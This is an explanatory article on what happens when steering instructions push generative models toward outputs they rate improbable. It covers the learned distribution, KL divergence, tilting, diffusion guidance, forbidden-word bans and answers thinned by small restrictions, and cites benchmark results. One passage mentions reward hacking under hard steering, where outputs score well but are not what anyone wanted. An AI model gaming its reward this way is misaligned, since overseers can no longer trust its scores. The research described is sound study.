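# What happens when a steering instruction pushes a model far from its learned data distribution

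## What a model has learned, and how an instruction moves it

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples it was trained on. Training gives the model a set of probabilities, so it produces some outputs often and others hardly ever. People can steer the model when they use it by adding a written instruction, setting a target number, or directly changing its internal calculations, among other methods. Most steering is toward outputs the model would produce fairly often anyway. Problems can arise when the steering is toward an output to which the model gives a very low probability. Sometimes the steering still works, but the model may instead produce its usual output, or produce what was requested with something else wrong in it.

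### The learned distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the text before it. A trained model's learned distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible outputs, given its input.

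Aboulalaâ (2026) warns in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a highly probable text is typical but not necessarily correct. A false statement can be very probable if people often write it, and an ungrammatical sentence has a small but nonzero probability. This is partly because training severely penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to text that occurs in the training data, but has no such penalty for giving a little probability to text that never occurs there. A trained model therefore gives small probabilities to an enormous range of outputs about which it has learned almost nothing, and an instruction to produce something improbable may well lead to one of them.

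Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, a network receives pictures with random noise mixed in and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time. A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million numbers, so nobody can list every possible picture with its probability. We can observe the learned distribution only by running the model many times and seeing how often each kind of picture comes out.

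The first training produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Few people use a base model directly. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. A common method rewards highly rated answers and penalizes drifting away from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) showed that this method amounts to a Bayesian update, in which the original model supplies the prior probabilities and the reward supplies the evidence. The result is another probability distribution, usually a narrower one. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) reports a large drop in one case, from about 12 plausible next tokens at the start of an answer before the further training to about 1.2 after it.

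Some models give answers that are too varied rather than too narrow, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), and more training can correct either problem. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), one model asked for a day of the week answered Wednesday 80% of the time. After training meant to spread its answers, the share of its most common answer fell to roughly 40%. Training image generators on people's preferences can leave them with a single style or with overexposed pictures. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes this to biases in the scoring model used to estimate those preferences.

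The same answer can be rare for a base model and common for the instruction-tuned model built from it, so "unlikely" has to mean unlikely for a specific model and input. The prior, which is what the model would probably output without the steering instruction, also depends on the model and input.

### Ways of steering

The most familiar steering instruction is a prompt, the text that a user types. A system instruction is also text, but a product's developer places it before the conversation, and it applies to every exchange. Both change the model's input without changing the model itself.

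Some models accept a target value. Developers train such a model on examples each labeled with a number, such as the score a player reached in a game, and the user later enters the score they want. The user can enter a score higher than any in the training data.

Guidance is a standard way to steer diffusion models. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the software exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. The guidance scale w sets how much. Setting w = 1 gives ordinary conditional sampling, and larger values push harder toward the prompt. Some papers use s for the extra push alone, so w = s + 1, which follows from the definitions in *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026).

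A steering vector is a direction in a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes on the way to the next token. Researchers find it by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and subtracting one average from the other. Adding the vector to the activations while the model runs strengthens the corresponding trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

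### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

Researchers apply this phrase to at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

The phrase most often describes an unfamiliar input. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) uses it for inputs that differ significantly from the training data, such as new kinds of object. Even in this sense, definitions vary. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) treats rangoli, a South Asian decorative art form, as out of distribution for an image classifier because it is not one of the classifier's categories, although similar patterns may have appeared in the training data. Truly unfamiliar inputs are hard to identify for a language model trained on an enormous body of text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on simple stories free of typing errors, so that any misspelt word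 is new to it.

An ordinary input can require an improbable output. "Write a love story in which nobody has a name" is plain English, but the story it requires is unusual. Conversely, a string of gibberish is an unfamiliar input, but the reply may be a very predictable one, such as a polite request to rephrase.

Finally, the phrase can describe an internal state that no ordinary input produces, also called off-manifold. A steering vector can create such a state from a familiar prompt. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt reproduces the steered state. With prompts, the trouble is mainly improbable outputs, but steering vectors and strong guidance can also produce abnormal internal states.

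### Surprisal and KL divergence

The surprisal of an output is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An output with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, one at 1% has 6.6 bits, and one at one in a million has about 20. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so its surprisal is the sum of the tokens' surprisals. Almost any particular long text is extremely improbable, so people usually compare the average surprisal per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average.

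Surprisal belongs to a single output. KL divergence measures how far one whole distribution lies from another:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

Here p is the model's distribution before steering and q is its distribution after. The sum over all outputs x averages how much more probable, on a log scale, steering has made the outputs that now appear. It is zero only if steering changes nothing. The order of p and q matters. If steering makes a model always give an answer that it used to give 1% of the time, KL(q‖p) is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. KL(p‖q) is infinite, because q gives zero probability to the answers that p gives the other 99% of the time.

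That 6.6 is also the surprisal of the answer, because conditioning a model on an event gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original equals the event's surprisal. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) identifies this conditioned distribution as the closest to the original model, in KL divergence, of all those whose outputs always meet a given yes-or-no condition. It discards the outputs that fail and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) sets the same target for models that solve reasoning problems, filtering out the wrong answers and keeping the relative probabilities of the right ones.

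The literal way to condition a model on an instruction is to draw outputs and discard those that don't follow it. If 1% of outputs follow it, this takes an average of a hundred draws for each output kept, and if one in a million do, it takes a million. Steering is a substitute that takes much less computation.

### Ninety-nine white swans and a black one

Suppose that a language model writes short stories with a swan in them, and that the swan is white 99 times for every time it is black. A user who wants a black swan adds an opening line that sets the story in Western Australia, where black swans are native. Suppose also that, in the model's learned distribution, this line is 20 times as likely to open a black-swan story as a white-swan story. (All the numbers are invented.)

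In a sample of 10,000 of the model's stories, 9,900 would have a white swan and 100 a black one. The line opens 99 of the white-swan stories (1%) and 20 of the black-swan stories (20%). Conditioning on the line keeps only those 119 stories. The instruction therefore raises the probability of a black swan from 1% to 20 in 119, or 17%, which is a large effect, but the user still gets the wrong swan 83% of the time.

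The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence to give the new odds. In logarithms, the prior puts 6.6 bits against the black swan and the instruction puts 4.3 bits in favour, so the user is 2.3 bits short of even odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models respond to steering in this additive way. In this account, examples in a prompt accumulate as evidence, while a steering vector shifts the prior odds by a fixed amount whatever the input, so either could supply the missing bits. The paper limits the rule to moderate steering strengths, because a large enough vector pushes the activations out of the region where the formula applies.

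For an instruction-tuned model, an instruction that named the colour outright would normally be much stronger evidence than 20 to 1, so the named colour would become more likely than white. The prior can still outweigh the instruction when the prior is very lopsided, or when the model's training makes the instruction weak evidence.

Tilting is a way to push harder with the same evidence. It reweights each output by a power of how well the output fits the condition:

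new weight of x = p(x) × L(x)ʷ

Here L(x) is the probability of the instruction given the output x. Setting w = 0 leaves the prior unchanged, and w = 1 gives conditioning, which *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) derives from Bayes' rule. With w = 2, the evidence of 20 to 1 becomes 400 to 1, so the black swan leads by 400 to 99 and appears about 80% of the time. It becomes the more likely output once w passes roughly 1.5. With a strict yes-or-no condition, L(x) would be either 0 or 1, and raising it to a positive power would change nothing. Tilting therefore differs from conditioning only when outputs can fit the instruction to different degrees, as they can with most requests made in words.

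However, the power applies to everything associated with the condition, including things the user never asked for, such as eucalyptus trees. Suppose these trees appear in one story in ten, whatever the colour of the swan, and the Western Australian line is six times as likely in stories that have them.

| Power w | Stories with a black swan | Stories with eucalyptus | KL divergence from the prior, swan colour only |
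|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 1% | 10% | 0 bits |
| 1 (conditioning) | 17% | 40% | 0.5 bits |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 4.6 bits |
| 3 | 99% | 96% | 6.5 bits |

The rise to 40% is correct because eucalyptus appears in 40% of the stories that actually open with the line. At w = 2, eucalyptus appears twice that often, so the user gets the swan but in an exaggerated version of Western Australia.

Lu proves that a tilted distribution gives the best possible balance between fit and KL divergence for its strength, so no other reweighting can achieve the same fit with less divergence. Lu also notes that a hard push still risks mode collapse, in which the outputs shrink to a few kinds, and reward hacking, in which they score well but aren't what anyone wanted. Guidance in image generators is less exact than tilting because it applies the power to half-finished, noisy pictures. The result matches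 a true tilt of the finished pictures only at w = 1. Above that, according to the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), the pictures typically match the condition more closely but vary less.

Chat products tilt and condition the distribution for every token, even when nobody is steering. A temperature below 1 tilts it toward tokens that are already probable, and a top-p setting conditions it on the smallest set of tokens that together hold, say, 95% of the probability. This cut helps keep mistakes out of the text. If implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, as in Aboulalaâ's illustration, a 500-token text sampled without the cut will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model will generate everything after it from text that includes the mistake. But the cut can also remove tokens that an unusual request needs. If the swan's colour depended on a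 single token, a 95% cut would prevent the unsteered model from ever describing a black swan.

### How steering fails

Five failures come up again and again when an instruction pushes a model toward improbable outputs:

- Reversion to the prior: the usual output comes back although the instruction asked for an unusual one, like the white swan under conditioning.
- Thinner answers: the model does what the instruction asks, and the answer is poorer than its ordinary work.
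- Overgeneralization: the instruction, or something it merely suggests, spreads to cases or traits that its author did not have in mind.
- Image artifacts: strong guidance distorts the picture or makes all the pictures alike, a weakness that *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (2026) treats as well known.
- Incoherence: the parts of the output no longer fit together, as in looping text, broken words or a hand with seven fingers.

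## Asking in words for something the model expects not to say

A prompt or system instruction that asks for an improbable output has to outweigh the model's prior. In the swan example, the line about Western Australia failed to do this. Researchers have found that real models also revert to the prior in tests with ciphers, forbidden words, altered games and requests for wrong answers.

### The same puzzle with a likely or an unlikely answer

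Some of the earliest systematic evidence comes from puzzles with a single right answer, where it should not matter how likely that answer is as text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words fell from 97% for likely answers to 53% for unlikely ones. When asked to count 29 letters, it answered 30, a number that occurs much more often in text.

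GPT-4's mistakes could be very fluent. When asked to decode a message whose letters had been shifted by 12 places, it returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," which has the same number of words and starts with the same letter. GPT-4 decoded the same sentence perfectly when the shift was 13, which is over 100 times more common in internet text.

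Bayes' rule may explain why performance on the rarer shift was so poor. A model that could carry out the shift reliably would have overwhelming evidence for the right letters, so the probability of the sentence would hardly matter. If the model decodes unreliably, the evidence is weak and the prior biases the output toward a plausible sentence. The prior should therefore matter less as models get better at carrying out the shift.

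The probability of the input mattered too, though less. GPT-4 correctly encoded likely sentences in the 13-place cipher 21% of the time and unlikely ones 11% of the time. Other kinds of network also default to a safe answer on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs moved further from the training data, predictions often drifted toward a single constant answer. This was roughly the answer that would minimize average error without seeing the input. For an image classifier, that means giving each label a probability of about its frequency in the training data.

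### Forbidden words

Forbidding a word allows a more exact measurement, because a researcher can compute the word's probability with and without the ban. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, did this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. The test used 2,500 prompts that each had one natural one-word answer, such as "Spill the ___" or "The capital of France is ___". A prompt was included only if a second language model produced the intended word without being shown it.

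Rana first measured the probability that the model would answer with the expected word when no instruction forbade it. Rana then added an instruction not to use that word and drew 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all.

| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that used it despite the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 1,004 | 5% |
| 20% to 40% | 165 | 14% |
| 40% to 60% | 146 | 21% |
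| 60% to 80% | 282 | 22% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 44% |

A logistic curve summarizes these results. If P₀ is the word's probability without the ban, the probability of a violation is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the model would complete "The capital of France is ___" with "Paris" 95% of the time. Then 2.76 × 0.95 is about 2.62, which leaves an exponent of 0.33. Since e^0.33 is about 1.39, the curve gives a probability of 1 / 2.39, or 42%, that the model still says "Paris" despite the ban, which is less than half the original rate. For a word that starts at 50%, the same calculation gives 17%. Even at P₀ = 1 the curve reaches only 45%, so the ban works more than half the time at every starting probability.

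The curve describes averages, so it predicts the result for a large group of prompts better than for any single prompt. Of the 903 prompts in the bottom row, the model obeyed the ban on 465 when it chose the most probable token at each step. The ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 on those prompts, but by only 0.19 on the other 438. The 44% is therefore an average over prompts where the ban nearly always holds and prompts where it mostly fails. Rana points out that part of the gap between the two groups follows from the definitions, because a prompt could count as a failure only if the word had stayed likely.

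Forbidding a word can also make the model more likely to use it. In the top row, where the model would rarely have used the word anyway, 62 prompts failed, and in those the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. In the other 942, it lowered the probability by an average of 0.02. These changes roughly cancel, so forbidding an unlikely word had little effect on average. A developer who adds a list of forbidden words as a precaution may therefore cause the model to use a few that it otherwise wouldn't have.

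Across all levels, the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures. In 40% it lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to prevent the failure, and in the remaining third it made little difference. Rana suggests banning a category instead, such as all cities rather than "Paris", but did not test this.

The test was also hard because the model had to answer in exactly one word. A question about the capital of France has no true one-word answer once "Paris" is forbidden. Most real requests leave room to rephrase, although the rephrased answer may be less informative. Rana reran every experiment after finding errors in the first version of the paper, so older summaries contain different figures.

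### Where the prior enters

A language model computes its next token in a series of layers, each of which updates the activations from the previous one. A technique called the logit lens estimates what the model would output if it stopped at an intermediate layer, by applying the model's final step to that layer's activations. In the 28-layer model that Rana studied, the forbidden word's probability was almost zero until layer 22, then rose steeply. It peaked around layer 25 and fell when the ban worked, but kept rising when the ban failed.

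In these last layers, attention, which brings in information from elsewhere in the text, pushed weakly against the forbidden word. The feed-forward networks, which process each position separately, pushed strongly toward it even when the ban succeeded, and more strongly when it failed. Rana also replaced activations in the last layers with activations from a run without the ban. Where the ban had worked, this raised the word's probability by up to 0.38, which is good evidence that these layers carry the instruction's effect.

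The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "do not" in 90% of the cases where a ban failed and 93% of the cases where it succeeded, so attending more to the forbidden word cannot explain why bans fail.

If the prior interferes only at certain points, the right answer might already exist elsewhere in the network. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) looked for it in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In one example, the model decoded all seven letters of "infidel" correctly, one by one, and then answered "infield".

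To find the prior, they asked the model to guess an answer before it had seen the puzzle, then compared its ranking of the possible answers with the ranking at each layer while it worked on the real puzzle. Most layers matched the prior on nearly all questions or on almost none. As remedies, they tried adding the words "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt and lightly fine-tuning the model, with a short round of further training on 2,000 to 8,000 examples.

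| | Counting letters | Shift cipher | Forming acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| With the added sentence | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| After fine-tuning the whole model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| After fine-tuning one layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The added sentence contains no information about the puzzle, yet it roughly quadrupled accuracy on two of the three tasks. This suggests that the model could already have given many more right answers than it did. However, the sentence barely helped with the cipher, so it does not work reliably.

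Fine-tuning worked much better, but the result is harder to interpret, because training might simply have taught the model the task. Zhang and colleagues made sure that no answer in the test had appeared in training. They also trained the model on multiplying three-digit numbers and on writing out a given number of letters, where every correct answer is a rare string and the prior gives little advantage to any of them. The model improved much less on these tasks. After training, it made more counting mistakes on longer lists than on shorter ones, and its accuracy no longer peaked at multiples of ten. This supports the idea that training removed an obstacle, although it probably also taught the model something. Two attempts to remove the prior by editing a single direction in the activations brought no significant improvement.

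### Instructions that go against training

For an instruction-tuned model, the prior includes habits from its further training, such as correct spelling, neat lists and true answers. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests models on instructions that go against these habits. It has eight types of question, each reversing a convention that training examples usually follow. There are 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese.

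One prompt asks for ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs. Another asks for three sentences about traffic lights with one, two and three typing errors respectively. A third asks ten easy questions and requires exactly five wrong answers. Other prompts are multiple-choice questions with no correct option, which the model should point out. Language models graded the answers, and reached 98% accuracy when the designers compared their grades with those of human experts.

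The highest English score was 76%, from OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting, and the lowest was 30%. Scores also varied widely by type of instruction. GPT-4.1 succeeded 83% of the time when asked for code without comments, but only 31% of the time when asked for deliberately wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero on deliberately wrong answers in English and 26% in Chinese. Doing well on ordinary instructions did not guarantee a high score here. One large Qwen3 model ranked fifth on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, but fifteenth on this test.

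These scores do not isolate the prior, since a model may fail because the task is hard. Getting exactly five answers wrong requires keeping count, and *Inverse IFEval* has no ordinary version of each question for comparison. Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) included an ordinary version in *Absurd World*. They gave 14 models a written commentary on a soccer shootout with five shots per team and asked who had won. They also changed the rules while keeping the counting equally easy. In one version a team scored by missing the net, in another the lowest score won, and in a third the teams earned ice cream instead of points.

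Most changes made little difference. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 96% under the ordinary rules, 95% when the lowest score won and 97% with ice cream. Scoring by missing lowered it to 91%. Albright and colleagues warn that such errors may be chance slips rather than a tendency to revert to real soccer rules. Chance could explain a drop of a few points, but not the fall from 81% to 48% by Google's Gemma 2 27B, which was tested on 100 matches under each rule. If it had always applied the ordinary rule, it would have been right only about tied matches, roughly a quarter of the total, so it seems to have applied the new rule inconsistently.

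Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered accuracy further when misses scored, to 78%, and also lowered it under the ordinary rules, to 85%. The ordinary rules included no unusual rule to forget, so reversion to the prior cannot be the main reason for the drop. The questions in this part of the test also came from the half that models had most often answered wrongly, which would lower the scores anyway.

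### Asking for an unlikely answer some of the time

An instruction may ask a model to give an unusual output only some of the time, as when a simulation needs 30% of its characters to disagree with the majority. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The percentages evidently affected only which answer the model always gave.

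They measured the error as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for the two distributions to match. Across five target distributions, including a fair coin and an even choice among five numbers, the average error was 0.52. None of seven changes to the prompt reduced it below 0.43, including one that guided the model through a sampling procedure step by step. When they instead asked the model to state the probabilities, the error was 0.03. Asking for a list of 20 answers in one call did equally well, but the answers were not real random draws, because they came in nearly the same order every time.

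Raising the temperature could not solve the problem. In some cases, the gap between the two leading answers was so large that restoring a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the maximum was 2. A practical alternative is to have the model state the probabilities and use ordinary software to sample from them.

Further training appears to be a large part of the cause. Between the base and instruction-tuned models, the average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. In OLMo 2, whose developers released every stage of its training, the error increased at each stage after the base model. The base models were also inaccurate, so further training worsened an existing weakness.

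This affects researchers who use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of people and asked it questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For 57% of the combinations of person and question that they repeated, the model gave the same answer all 50 times. The error against the real survey results was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when they asked the model once for the distribution of answers. Varying the order of the options and the phrasing of the question between calls reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36.

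### Do larger and reasoning models escape?

Larger models are much better at following instructions to give an unlikely answer. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They asked for a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the correct answer to an arithmetic problem. A model failed if it gave the usual correct answer instead. They counted failures only on questions that the model had answered correctly when asked in the normal way, so that ordinary mistakes would not be counted as following the instruction. The table gives the failure rate on one dataset for each task.

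| Parameters | Choose a wrong option (school reading test) | Give the opposite sentiment (film reviews) | Double the answer (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96% | 94% | 61% |
| 2 billion | 98% | 84% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 81% | 37% | 20% |
| 9 billion | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| 27 billion | 4% | 9% | 18% |

The improvement is somewhat uneven. The largest model solved 97% of the arithmetic problems when asked normally, yet it failed to double the answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did. Farajidizaji and Raina do not explain why. Wording also mattered, especially for mid-sized models. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57% over three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points. That spread implies that the model nearly always followed one wording and mostly failed to follow the other two.

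The models had no chance to work through the tasks before answering, because the researchers had switched off the reasoning mode and, for two of the tasks, looked only at the first token of the answer. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, should do better if those steps supply stronger evidence for the right output.

The evidence mostly suggests that reasoning helps a model follow instructions that go against its habits. On *Inverse IFEval*, the reasoning version of the largest Qwen3 model scored 54% in English and 71% in Chinese, while the ordinary version scored 40% and 43%. Both reasoning models in the soccer test scored 100% under every set of rules when the prompt contained no examples. But reasoning can also strengthen a model's habit. On the English questions with no correct option, the reasoning version of that Qwen3 model scored 6%, while the ordinary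 version scored 35%.

Reasoning did not remove the influence of probability from the cipher tests either. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the shift cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. On easier tasks, probability affected only the number of tokens it used. The model formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens for the second letters, the rarer task. A near-perfect score can therefore hide a difficulty that would lower accuracy on a harder problem.

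Forbidden words may be less of a problem for larger models. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. After they forbade 42, it never chose that number in 200 calls, whereas Rana's curve, fitted to a much smaller model, would predict violations in about 31%. The comparison favors GPT-4o, because 99 other numbers were equally acceptable, while many of Rana's prompts left no good alternative. GPT-4o's choices were still not random after the ban, since it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

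Newer models have improved unevenly at random choice. When asked for a random number, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released by Anthropic in 2025, picked 47 in all 200 calls, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash picked 42 in 91% of them. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, varied much more, and picked its most common number, 73, in only 11%. When the instruction called for a 70/30 split between two answers, GPT-5.4 gave its more common answer 77% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time. GPT-5.4 still had large errors on most targets with five options. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how far the problem persists in those models.

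## Instructions that are obeyed at the cost of a poorer answer

A model can follow a steering instruction exactly and do the rest of the task badly. Asked how vaccines work, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 402 words in seven numbered steps. When the prompt also prohibited the word "the", it wrote one paragraph of 55 words. Unlike the models that used forbidden words anyway, it followed the instruction, but it left out most of the explanation.

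### A small ban and a much thinner answer

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in seven instruction-tuned models. They wrote 40 questions that call for several paragraphs, on subjects from gradient descent to job interviews, and tested each with eight restrictions. Six restrictions each banned one feature: commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or a set of linking words such as "however". The seventh banned both commas and colons, and the eighth banned both commas and lists.

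A language model then read the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side, in random order, and rated the comprehensiveness of each from 1 to 10. GPT-4o judged all seven models, with these results:

| Model | Change in comprehensiveness | Pairs in which the unrestricted answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −17% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −26% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −31% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −35% | 99% |
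| OLMo 3 7B | −38% | 96% |
| Qwen3 30B | −38% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −48% | 100% |

Two other judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated three of the models and ranked them in the same order. The paper reports losses of 14% to 48%, where the 14% is Mistral's loss based on GPT-4o-mini's ratings. These are drops in a rating, so a 48% loss does not mean 48% of the information disappeared. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, was the only closed model tested, so the size of the effect in current leading models is unknown.

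Ten people with graduate-level training in science or engineering also compared 960 pairs of answers from three of the models, without knowing that any answer was restricted. They rated the restricted answers less comprehensive, by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen2.5, which was very close to GPT-4o's ratings. Their ratings of correctness were lower too, by 6% to 22%.

To check whether the answers had merely become more concise, the study used GPT-4o to list the factual claims in the unrestricted answers to eight of the questions and look for each claim in the restricted ones. The restricted answers contained only 49.8% of the claims. This figure probably overstates the loss, because a second unrestricted answer would also omit some claims from the first, and the study doesn't report how many. When the prompt banned lists, Mistral's answers were slightly longer than its unrestricted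 ones and GPT-4o rated them only 3% less comprehensive, but they contained just 59% of the original claims.

The bans had a weaker and less consistent effect on base models. Llama's rating fell by 8% and Mistral's by 11%, while Qwen2.5's rose by 7%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning creates the problem by teaching a model a few templates for good answers, which a small ban can make unusable. Their figures only partly support this. Banning "the" lowered the Llama and Mistral base models' ratings by 23% and 24%, about as much as it lowered those of the instruction-tuned versions. Before any ban, the base models' answers were also rated lower, at about 6 compared with 8 or 9 for the instruction-tuned models. The study reports how often models obeyed the bans for only two instruction-tuned models, so the base models' ratings may have fallen little partly because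 those models ignored the instruction.

### Is the restricted text simply improbable?

The model may give a short answer because a long answer without commas is very improbable. Conditioning on the absence of commas can have this effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that each sentence a model writes has a 50% chance of containing no comma. A five-sentence answer would then avoid commas one time in 32, and a thirty-sentence answer about one time in a billion. Conditioning would therefore raise the odds of the short answer over the long one by a factor of more than 30 million.

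Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested the explanation in two ways, using ten questions and the bans on commas and "the". They had each model answer freely, then rewrite its answer to obey the ban. They also measured each answer's perplexity under the corresponding base model. A perplexity of 2 means the text was about as hard to predict as a series of choices between two equally likely tokens.

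| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length kept with the ban in the original prompt | 49% | 52% | 13% |
| Length kept after rewriting | 96% | 91% | 59% |
| Perplexity of the unrestricted answer | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Perplexity of the short answer | 2.5 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Perplexity of the rewritten answer | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.1 |

The rewriting shows that the models could produce much longer answers under the ban than they did at first. However, the rewrite request also included an instruction to stay comprehensive, which the original prompt lacked, so just asking for a thorough answer might have recovered some of the length.

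Llama's long rewritten answers were almost as predictable as its unrestricted ones. The short answers from Llama and Qwen2.5 were less predictable per token than their long rewrites, so these models were not choosing the more probable wording. Mistral's short answers were more predictable than its long rewrites, which contradicts the paper's general statement that short answers were not more predictable. Qwen2.5's rewrites had 2.5 times the perplexity of its unrestricted answers. When commas were banned, the figure was 3.3 times, and the model recovered only 40% of its length, compared with 79% when "the" was banned. The low probability of text without commas may well explain part of this difference.

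Perplexity is an average per token, though, while conditioning acts on the whole answer. Before rounding, Llama's rewrites had 1.15 times the perplexity of its unrestricted answers. The difference is only 0.2 bits per token, but about 120 bits over 600 tokens. The perplexity test therefore cannot rule out the effect in the invented comma example.

Restrictions that hardly change the probability of a long answer provide better evidence. Semicolons are rare in ordinary prose, yet banning them lowered Llama's rating by 26% and Qwen2.5's by 41%. A separate test used a prompt instruction to skip openers such as "Certainly!", which restricts only the first few words of an answer. Qwen2.5's answers shrank from 448 words to 113, and their rating fell by 40%. Improbability alone cannot explain losses like these, but it remains a plausible secondary cause, mainly when Qwen2.5 was told not to use commas.

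The models seem to switch to a different kind of answer almost at once. Without a ban, Llama opened its explanation of gradient descent with a bold title, but under a ban it began in plain prose. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple formulas, to predict an answer's length from the model's activations before the model had written anything. The probes explained 51% of the variation in length for Mistral, 75% for Llama and 93% for Qwen2.5. On the two base models tested, they did worse than always guessing the average length.

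The researchers call the loss a planning failure, but the probes are weak evidence of a plan. The probes' data included prompts with and without bans, so a probe that only detected a ban could predict a shorter answer. In Qwen2.5, a probe on the first layer tested explained 77% of the variation. The probes might still help to screen instructions, because the information they detect is available early.

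In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of improbability in another way. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, extracted five properties of each answer, such as its method, style and length, and asked the questions again with those properties as requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still succeeded on 91% of the questions on average, but many models with 32 to 72 billion parameters succeeded on only 65% to 82%.

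The model had already produced an answer with these properties, so it could clearly meet the requirements, though an exact word count is an unlikely target even when it comes from the model's own answer. Some failures would also have occurred on any second attempt. In mathematics, six models lost an average of 5% of their successes when the question was only reworded at greater length, about half of what they lost when the requirements were added.

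### Why ordinary scoring can miss the loss

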